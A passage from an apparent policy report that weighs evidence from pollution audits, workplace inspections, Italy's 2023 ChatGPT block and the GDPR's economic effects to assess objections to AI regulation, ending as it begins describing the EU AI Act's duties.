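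The reform did not clearly change how many plants filed an audit. In each year, between about a quarter and a third of them filed none. Some said the rule did not apply to them, and most of the New York employers who answered the Cornell researchers said the same about their hiring software. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

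The experiment made the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution figures that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who gets higher pay but no checks can take the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faces checks but still depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient. A city that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes could not expect the same result.

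### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006 California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least five years.

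The researchers counted compensation claims instead of using companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often find that the logs are incomplete and make companies fill them in, so an inspection alone can raise the recorded injury rate. When the federal government fined a few large factories for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. Anyone measuring AI oversight by the number of reported incidents would have the same problem.

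The study also tested the claim that inspections destroy jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment was 2.7% higher at inspected companies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so any job losses were probably tiny. The estimate for sales was close to zero, but its interval ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so a substantial loss of sales remains possible.

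Nobody measured what the companies spent to make their workplaces safer. Their compensation costs had averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine estimates a saving of $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection because he includes indirect costs such as lost production. Those costs come from an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at them, so $33,000 is the more cautious estimate.

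The word "Randomized" in the study's title is slightly too strong. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study, classed it as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence as "moderate". The inspection agency had chosen the inspected companies by lot, but the researchers did not know which other companies had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group from companies that looked similar. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies on the list. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

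### Smaller effects in larger studies

The same researchers later studied a lottery for which, this time, they knew which workplaces had not been selected. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used it between 2001 and 2010 to choose which workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result that large about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the evidence highly suggestive but not strong. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and the researchers found no effect on the workplaces' sales,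 jobs or survival.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reached a larger figure than the 3% from the same programme, 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The 3% is the effect of winning the lottery, which understates the effect of a visit because about a fifth of the winners were never inspected and about a quarter of the losers were inspected within the next three years. But the researchers committed to the 3% calculation in advance, which guards against choosing the most flattering method. Inspections seem to prevent some injuries, though the effect may well be smaller than the California study suggested.

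The effect of an inspection may also be shorter. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the fact that OSHA gave priority to workplaces whose injury rate was above a cutoff, so a factory just above it was much more likely to be inspected than an almost identical one just below. Inspections reduced the more serious cases, but in an earlier draft Li and Singleton (2017) found the reduction only in the year after the visit, and most clearly in manufacturing.

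Another Californian study, by the research organisation RAND, examined the state's requirement that employers have a programme for preventing injuries. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that injuries fell by 20% at workplaces that inspectors had cited for breaking the programme's specific requirements. However, RAND found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule came in. It concluded that many employers had not heard about the requirements, or were not worried enough about the penalties to comply. The rule therefore looks futile from the statewide figures, even though it looks effective at the workplaces that inspectors cited.

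OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces, and it and the state agencies can visit less than 1% of them a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented almost as many.

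### What made the checks work

Someone other than the company chose and paid the checker in all of these successful checks. The claim that this independence matters rests mostly on the Gujarat experiment, the only study that compared this arrangement with the usual one. Its effect was large enough to take seriously. Changing who hired, paid and checked the auditor turned a system that everyone involved considered worthless into one that produced mostly accurate reports.

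Accurate reports were not enough by themselves. The Gujarat plants that cleaned up were those facing closure, and the Californian employers in RAND's study improved after an inspector cited them. The makers of face-analysis software risked no legal penalty, but they were under pressure from newspaper coverage and from competitors that could advertise a better product. This pressure works on famous companies with customers who care, but it would be much weaker on a vendor that sells résumé filters to employers whose applicants never learn its name.

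New York's Local Law 144 lacks most of these features. The State Comptroller's staff did something like the engineers' repeat checks on the city agency's work, and they also found far more problems than the first check had. But they did this only once, and an auditor who knows that nobody will normally check again has the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat.

### From factories to software

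Some parts of the Gujarat reform should be easier with software. When an engineer returns to a factory ten days later, the smoke has changed, so the two readings never match exactly. A second auditor who runs the same test on the same version of a model should get nearly the same answer, which makes an invented result easier to catch. A software repair also reaches more people. A safer machine protects the workers in one factory, whereas Microsoft's update reached every customer who used its service.

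Other parts would be harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but most of what an AI audit measures has no agreed limit, and New York's law sets none. The engineers could take their own samples of smoke and water. An auditor of hiring software usually depends on the company's records, which often lack applicants' race or sex, and a second auditor using the same records would face the same gaps. In all three settings, the company could also prepare for the test if it knew what was coming. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on the day. A software company can tune a model to a known test and change it again after the audit.

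Random assignment of auditors would also need adjusting. It takes time to learn how a complicated company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of such companies stay for several years before moving on. This probably applies to frontier laboratories, for which some laws now require or encourage outside audits. The Gujarat experiment also does not show how companies would react to a levy that paid for auditors they had not chosen, because the researchers raised the common fund themselves.

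Harm is also easier to count in a factory, because an injured worker files a claim, while an applicant whom software wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it happened. Levine urged Congress to build evaluation into government programmes from the start. A regulator with thousands of AI deployers under its authority could do this by choosing at random which ones to inspect and publishing the results for both the inspected and uninspected companies. Even a comparison of 409 pairs of companies left the effect on sales very uncertain, however, and only a few dozen New York employers have published audits, so the city would need a law that clearly covered many more of them. Random inspections among a handful of frontier laboratories would reveal almost nothing, so a regulator would have to rerun the auditors' tests and compare each laboratory with its own earlier results.

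## Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, four months after OpenAI released it. Regulators seldom take an AI product away from its users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden block to study software developers. They concluded that such measures are often ineffective and can disrupt people's work. The case is therefore a test of both the futility and the backfire objections.

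### The order and OpenAI's response

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed subscribers' payment information, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) lists the bug among the grounds for the order, along with unlawful use of personal data and the lack of any system to keep children out. The Garante's main legal objection was that OpenAI had no valid basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models.

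The order applied to OpenAI, and the company did the blocking itself, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI turned away people who appeared to be connecting from Italy, but anyone using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, could appear to be somewhere else.

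OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and they spoke by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then ordered nine measures, with the block to be suspended once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data to users and non-users, let both groups object to it, and correct or erase false information about people. To train on users' data, it had to rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with them. It also had to ask users their age and exclude minors. The last two measures were a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

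ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page, offered people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased, and given all European users a form to keep their chats out of the training data. Returning Italian users saw a page with links to the new notices. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) reports that OpenAI had implemented most of the measures. According to the Garante's statement, quoted by ANSA (2023), some of the new information also reached people outside Europe.

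### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach, had begun training without identifying a legal basis, had not told people enough, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the publicity campaign. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

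OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) was based on which regulator had the power to decide the case. The GDPR gives a company that handles data across the EU one lead regulator, in the country of its main or only European office. The Garante formally accused OpenAI on 26 January 2024, and 20 days later Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland, as regulators in other countries had done.

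The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as two legal scholars stress in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The rule of a single lead regulator spares companies duplicate proceedings, which partly answers the objection that oversight is burdensome, but in this case it also meant that more than a year and a half of one regulator's work produced no penalty. The ruling came from a court of first instance and did not affect the 2023 orders. The GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people.

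### Two studies of the same week

In their first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared 1,786 developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Their preferred measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published one on an average day. On 3 and 4 April, the first two working days of the block, that share fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, or about half.

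The estimated 50% fall in output is uncertain. It amounts to 11 or 12 fewer people publishing a release on each of the two days, among the roughly 960 Italians who listed an organisation. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did developers who listed no organisation. The gap in releases nearly vanished over the next three working days.

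Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this study with a larger one that reached a different conclusion.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Working days studied after the block | Two, then three more | Four |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any of several kinds of output, such as saving new code, closing a reported problem or publishing a release |
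| Result for all developers studied | Half as many releases for two days, but only among those with an organisation | No clear change, except that they closed fewer reported problems |
| Result by age of GitHub account | Clear fall only for accounts opened before 2016 | Output up by 8% to 9% for accounts opened since 2017, little change for older ones |

The two studies' results differ mainly because they measure different things. Developers in the later study recorded some output on about 23% of days, almost ten times as often as developers in the first study published a release. A developer could easily postpone a release and keep writing code, so both results could be true. The first study also found its effect only among people who listed an organisation, whereas the second pooled everyone and grouped them by account age, a rough proxy for experience.

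The explanations are harder to reconcile. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had lost time looking for ways around the block. In 2024 they suggested that ChatGPT had been slowing down less experienced developers, who struggle to spot its mistakes. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The models have changed a great deal since, so the explanation may no longer apply even if it was right.

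The evidence for the gain among newer accounts is mixed. It is strongest for a measure of how often projects accepted a developer's proposed changes, which rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%. That average is too low for an ordinary acceptance rate and almost equals the share of days on which a developer had any change accepted, so the measure seems to reflect how often developers got changes accepted more than how good the changes were. Part of the gain may also be a return to normal, because in the last week before the block the measure fell in Italy relative to the other countries by about half as much as it later rose. For the broader measures of output, the evidence is weak after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

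*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites the later study as showing that experienced developers' lead over less experienced ones grew after the ban, but the study's estimates show that the gains went to people with newer accounts. The 2026 paper also concludes that generative AI often raises performance and narrows differences among similar workers, so most of the newer evidence gives little reason to think that novices generally do better without it.

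### Going round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky combined data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On 3 April, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher than this estimate. Google adjusts the scale for each country and period, so the figure does not mean that half of all searches were about VPNs. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of ordinary Tor users barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10%.

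Some Italians clearly tried to get round the block, but neither source reports how many reached ChatGPT. The fall in searches after the first day could mean that people had set up a VPN or that they had given up. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. People could also legally use AI tools that the order did not affect, such as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot.

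The block did not fully stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data during those four weeks, because some people got around it with VPNs, and nobody knows how much processing continued. The futility objection has some force here. But the Garante also wanted OpenAI to change its service, and VPN use did not weaken the pressure on it to do so. OpenAI could not lawfully serve a large European country until it complied, and it met the Garante's conditions for returning two days before the deadline.

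The timing suggests that the block mattered. OpenAI introduced the privacy notices and objection forms while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. The publicity campaign was due after the service had returned, and in 2024 the Garante found that OpenAI had not carried it out as ordered. OpenAI disputed this, and the court did not rule on it. The campaign may also have been harder to organise than a web form. OpenAI might have made some of the changes without the block, since it had good reason to expect questions from other European regulators. But the changes closely match the Garante's list and came within a month, so the block probably at least sped them up.

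A block like this puts pressure on a company only if the company wants to return to Italy. In early 2025 the Garante imposed a similar restriction on the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). A developer that had few Italian customers or ignored European law could accept the block indefinitely.

### Did the block hurt the people it protected?

The order was meant to protect people whose data OpenAI had collected, including many who had never used ChatGPT. The block harmed users, at least until they found a way round it, but not non-users, so the objection that it hurt some of the people it protected is partly right. In the studies of developers, the loss was small or brief, and the later study's estimates suggest a gain for less experienced developers.

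The objections that the block was futile and that it was burdensome apply to different users. A developer who had a VPN running by Monday afternoon lost a few hours, and OpenAI continued to process her data. A developer whose employer forbade VPNs lost ChatGPT for four weeks, but the order protected her data. The block could have made privacy worse if many Italians had signed up for VPN services that sell their customers' data, but neither study examined this.

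The privacy changes took effect when the block ended, and the order sets no expiry date for the forms and notices. The first study's data end on 11 April and the second's on 6 April, so neither can show how much the changes burdened OpenAI or its users, or how much they helped. A form for objecting protects only people who find and use it, and only if OpenAI then stops using their data. The age check was weak from the start because a 12-year-old could type in any age.

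The studies also show little about the block's effects after its first days. Over the four weeks it lasted, developers might have learned to work without ChatGPT, or missed it more. The GitHub data cover only public projects and count how often people do something, not what their work is worth. Nobody knows which developers used ChatGPT, so the averages mix daily users with people who had never used it. Translators, students and office workers may have reacted differently from developers.

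Kreitmeir and Raschky treated thousands of developers as separate pieces of evidence, but only one country blocked ChatGPT, so anything else that affected Italy alone that week would look like an effect of the block. Easter was one concern, because people may wind down for the holiday differently in Italy than in France. The researchers found no similar pattern in the same week before Easter in 2022, which eases that concern. A few days of one country's coding activity are also a poor guide to the GDPR's wider economic effects, which take years to appear in app stores, investment and market shares.

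## The GDPR's effects on apps, investment and market shares

The Garante blocked ChatGPT under the GDPR, which had applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. The GDPR is an obvious precedent for critics of AI regulation because it imposes duties on companies in every industry and governs data that AI developers need. Economists have also had years to measure its effects, which nobody can yet do for a broad AI law.

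Critics of the GDPR cite alarming figures. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a note by a Washington think tank, put the fall at more than 50% only six months after the law took effect. ITIF (2022) wrote that the GDPR had forced more than a third of apps out of Google's app store. Reason Foundation's *The tension between tech competition and regulating privacy* advises American lawmakers to watch what happened in Europe, because privacy rules can undermine competition. The research gives the entrenchment objection some support, but the two ITIF figures are among the weakest evidence for it.

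### What the law asks of companies

The GDPR defines personal data broadly, including names, addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. If it relies on consent, the person must agree through a clear act, and the company must list every outside company that receives the data. Companies may not process more data than they need. They must secure it, keep records, report breaches within 72 hours, and let people see, correct and delete their data. Foreign companies that serve people in the EU have the same duties.

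Some of these costs are fixed, such as the salary of a data protection officer, so they are a bigger burden for small companies. Others grow with the amount of data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites survey estimates that compliance costs an average of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and up to $70 million for the largest.

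The penalties also look harsher for small companies, because the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. A company with annual revenue of €2 billion could be fined up to 4% of it, while one with €2 million could be fined up to ten times its revenue. In practice, regulators do not fine small companies on that scale. Of 1,730 published fines, a quarter were under €2,000.

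### The trouble with comparing Europe and America

Most studies compare changes in the EU with changes elsewhere, the same method as in the earlier example of hiring complaints. In his review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), the Boston University economist Garrett Johnson explains that the method is less reliable than usual here because the law also changed what happened outside Europe. A Canadian shop that delivers to France must comply, and some international companies applied the European rules to all their customers. If the comparison group changes too, the study understates the law's effect.

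Using American deals as the comparison can also overstate Europe's loss. If American investors move ten deals from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses ten deals, but the gap between the two cities widens by 20. As with the Italian block, an unrelated shock that hit only the EU would distort the results too. The start date is also uncertain, because the EU passed the law in April 2016 and companies had two years to prepare.

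The law also affects the data economists use. If 100 of a website's 1,000 visitors refuse to let it record their visits, its records show a 10% fall in traffic even though nobody has left. Goldberg's *Balancing Act*, a policy brief for Stanford, points out that such a fall would mean the GDPR was working. A fall in real visits would be a cost to business.

### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use outside companies, called vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors, host videos and add social-media buttons. Many vendors track people across sites, so privacy regulators watch them closely. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, while appearing to browse from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

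| | One week after the law applied | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Concentration, the degree to which a few companies dominate a market, rose because websites were more likely to keep their biggest vendors, mainly Google and Facebook, than their small ones. Suppose websites have 1,000 connections to vendors, 400 of them to one large company. If they cut 150 connections, all to small vendors, the large company's share rises from 40% to 47% even though it gains no customers.

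Three-quarters of the cut came within two days of the deadline, which makes it hard to attribute to anything but the law. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a separate study by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found fewer connections and higher concentration. Websites with audiences outside the EU made cuts too, which indicates that the law's effects spread beyond the EU.

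Concentration rose whether or not a website asked for consent, so the shift must have come from websites choosing larger vendors, not from visitors trusting famous names more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product or a lower legal risk. They did not observe prices, so they cannot say whether Google or Facebook used the larger share to charge more.

The table is not enough to tell whether the effect lasted, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have kept doing so without the law. If vendor use would otherwise have grown by 1% a month, a return to May's level in December would still have left it about 7% lower than without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites from which to estimate that growth, so they put more weight on the figures for the first week.

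Much of the drop was what the law intended, since each connection a website cut meant one fewer company that might receive its visitors' data. But the remaining data went to fewer companies. This is an awkward result for a privacy law, because concentration increased mostly among vendors that use personal data.

### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about 32% between late 2017 and the end of 2018. About 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with 100,000 in a usual quarter. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

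Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support more recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its app store's ten years. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR began to apply, when more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

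Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits. The Oxford researchers say that Janßen's team missed the December announcement. Comparing countries does not show whether the GDPR or Google caused the exits. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from six places outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the GDPR or a cleanup of Google's store could have produced this pattern if it affected developers everywhere.

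Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave in the next quarter as those that didn't. This pattern also fits both explanations, because Google was removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. Either way, the apps that left had only about 3% of all usage, so users lost little.

The fall in new apps is better evidence against the law. The number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which a clean-up of Google's store cannot easily explain. The decline began before May 2018 in both stores, either because developers saw the law coming or because the app business was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed.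 The survey left out developers who had already gone out of business. The GDPR very probably deterred some apps, but nobody has shown that it deterred half of them.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. The estimate depends on how easily one app can replace another. In their model, the benefit is roughly proportional to the number of apps raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ approaches 1 as apps become perfect substitutes. They estimated σ at 0.36, so if 52.8% of apps remain, the benefit falls to about 0.528^0.64, or 66% of its former level. If σ were 0.8, users would lose about 12%.

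The calculation also assumes that the missing apps would have been as good on average as the others. Some evidence supports this, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, almost as much as the number of all new apps. But the calculation attributes the whole fall in launches to the GDPR, which is the disputed part. The fall lasted into 2020, when Google's store had about 60,000 launches a quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the law.

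### Investment in start-ups

The estimate that ITIF reported comes from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), which compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in the United States and elsewhere. The estimates have varied between versions and summaries. ITIF reported 18% fewer deals. A later press release by DCI, a research group that published the analysis, reported 26.1% fewer deals and 33.8% less money per deal. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* gives a single figure of 36%.

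Together, DCI's two figures mean that total investment was about 51% lower than it would otherwise have been (0.739 × 0.662 ≈ 0.49). This estimate is relative to other regions, so it overstates Europe's loss if some of the money moved to American start-ups. It also covers only a short period, and DCI's own release says that the long-run effect is unclear. Data Catalyst, an organisation that promotes the data economy, helped pay for Wagman's work, though that does not make the estimates wrong.

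The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found much smaller effects after the EU passed the law in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018. It found the largest effects among newer companies, companies that work with data and companies that sell to consumers. This supports the entrenchment objection, but it may also reflect the law's purpose, if some of those companies planned to make money from data that people had not agreed to share. The study cannot separate investors who avoided bad business models from investors who avoided legal costs.

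Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that after the GDPR, American investors were less likely to invest alone in European start-ups or to lead a group of investors, which normally involves assessing the company and organising the financing. In the deals that went ahead, lead investors were based closer to the start-ups. A young company in Lisbon might therefore raise the same amount from local funds but lose an experienced backer in California.

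### Storing less data

Demirer and colleagues, in a study they revised in February 2026, cover ordinary businesses as well as technology companies. They used the records of a large cloud-computing provider, which rents out storage and computing power, to compare roughly 16,000 companies that used data centres only in Europe with a similar number that used them only in the United States. One of the economists works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

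European companies stored about 13% less data than comparable American ones in the first year after the law took effect and about 26% less in the second. Their data may still have grown, but more slowly. If an American company's data grew from 100 to 200 terabytes, a similar European company's might have grown to only 149. Computing fell by 15%, which suggests that companies had been using at least some of the data they gave up. The gap stopped widening in late 2020 and early 2021, though the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make those months hard to interpret.

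The economists then calculated that a 22.4% increase in the cost of data would produce this behaviour. Data makes up 23% of these companies' combined spending on data and computing, which is itself a small part of their total costs. Variable production costs therefore rose by about 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for service companies and 0.1% for manufacturers.

The cost of data rose more for small companies, by 28.6% for the fifth with the fewest employees compared with about 14% for the fifth with the most. If total costs rose in the same proportion, a small software company would pay about 0.8% more and a large one about 0.4% more. That difference would seldom drive a company out of business. So if the GDPR did push small companies out, fixed costs or lost advertising income must have been the main cause. This study measured neither, and it left out multinational companies.

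The GDPR was meant to make companies store less data, but the records show only how much data each company stored, not what kind. In these records, a manufacturer that deleted old customer files looks the same as one that stopped analysing sensor readings because its lawyers were nervous.

### What people gained

Economists have studied the law's costs far more than its benefits, because privacy has no market price. Johnson finds evidence that companies collect less data about people, and thinks this points to a real improvement in privacy. The app data show one such reduction.

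| Share asking for at least one sensitive permission | Before the GDPR | After |
|---|---|---|
| New apps | 50% | 44% |
| New apps, weighted by how much people use them | 57% | 47% |
| All available apps, weighted in the same way | 75% | 71% |

Apps had been growing less intrusive before 2018. When Janßen and colleagues accounted for that trend, the law's estimated effect on new apps shrank from 6.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

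People also used their right to refuse tracking. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied this on travel websites and, according to Demirer and colleagues, found that the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers on average. Janßen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that higher value per customer can make up for having fewer customers. If 10% of visitors refuse, the others have to be worth about 11% more for the website to break even. Where that happens, the people who refused gain some privacy and the website loses little revenue. But in the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue.

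There is no agreed way to weigh these gains against the costs, but the cloud study allows a rough comparison. Demirer and colleagues put the added production costs at €18.1 billion a year across the industries they analysed, or about €40 for each person in the EU. If the average person values the protection at more than €40 a year, the law is worth these particular costs. The estimate leaves out fixed compliance costs and lost innovation, so people would have to value the protection more highly for the law to be worth its full cost.

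Johnson reports that the GDPR had no apparent effect on how much content websites provide or on the networks that connect the internet, two areas where losses had been feared.

### Slow enforcement

In 2020, 21 of 30 national data protection regulators said they did not have enough money, staff or technical resources. No regulator fined a website for breaking the cookie rules until December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. By then, most websites that asked for consent used banners that made accepting cookies easier than refusing them, and some loaded cookies before the visitor had answered.

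This probably explains part of the recovery in the use of vendors, as websites that had cut connections for fear of fines restored them when none came. Only advertising vendors, the group that regulators criticised most, remained both less used and more concentrated at the end of 2018. Advertising also depends more on personal data than most other services, so regulators' attention may not be the only reason.

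If fear of enforcement did keep the changes in place, then weak enforcement let both the privacy gain and the harm to competition fade, and stricter enforcement might have preserved both. The futility and entrenchment objections would therefore trade off against each other here. Demirer and colleagues looked for a similar pattern between countries and found that companies with stricter regulators cut their data by an extra 6.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.7 points more to 3.1 points less. Their measure of strictness came from a 2008 survey of how companies perceived their regulators, so it is a poor guide to what regulators did a decade later.

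Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share, perhaps because a fine based on worldwide revenue can exceed everything a company earns in Europe. For such a company, the safest choice is to drop a few vendors or leave Europe. Capping fines based on European revenue would weaken the incentive to do either, but it would also weaken the law's power over foreign companies.

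### Would exempting small companies help?

The GDPR has no minimum company size, as Demirer and colleagues (2023) noted in a presentation of their work. Lawmakers who write rules for AI can exempt small companies, which would remove much of the fixed cost that may have deterred app developers and investors. The exemption would matter most for duties such as audits and documentation. An exemption from paperwork would not help with rules that reduce revenue, because a developer who sells users' data would lose that income even if she did not have to hire a data protection officer.

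The website study suggests that exempting small vendors from a law may not protect them. Websites dropped small vendors because of the websites' own legal risk. Suppose an AI law exempts a ten-person company that sells software for screening loan applicants, but holds banks responsible for the software they use. A bank that fears a fine may still choose a large vendor with a legal department and many certificates. The small vendor would then have lower costs but fewer customers. The bank would have even more reason to choose the large vendor if it also had to check the software's use of personal data under the GDPR.

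Investors may also give the exemption little weight, because they back start-ups that they expect to outgrow it. But the GDPR governs personal data, which almost every company uses, whereas a rule that covers only frontier models would not apply to most start-ups or their customers. The European figures are therefore a better guide to laws on AI in hiring, lending and similar uses than to laws on the largest developers.

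Lawmakers could find out which of these effects is larger by recording who supplies whom before an AI law applies and again afterwards. Economists were able to do this for websites because a visitor's browser reveals every vendor that a site contacts. But nobody outside a bank can see whose model scored a loan application, so a regulator would have to require banks to report it.

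## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act: estimated costs and overlapping duties

The main duties of the EU's AI Act will not apply to hiring and lending software until December 2027, so European regulators still have time to record who supplies banks and employers with AI. Colorado passed a comparable law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before any company had to obey it. People have argued for years about what the two laws would cost, but every figure for their main duties is a forecast. The claim that the duties repeat existing ones is easier to test, because it depends mostly on what the laws require.

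### The EU's duties and their new dates

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems used for sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and systems that serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

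The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. Before selling the system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and register the system in an EU database. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

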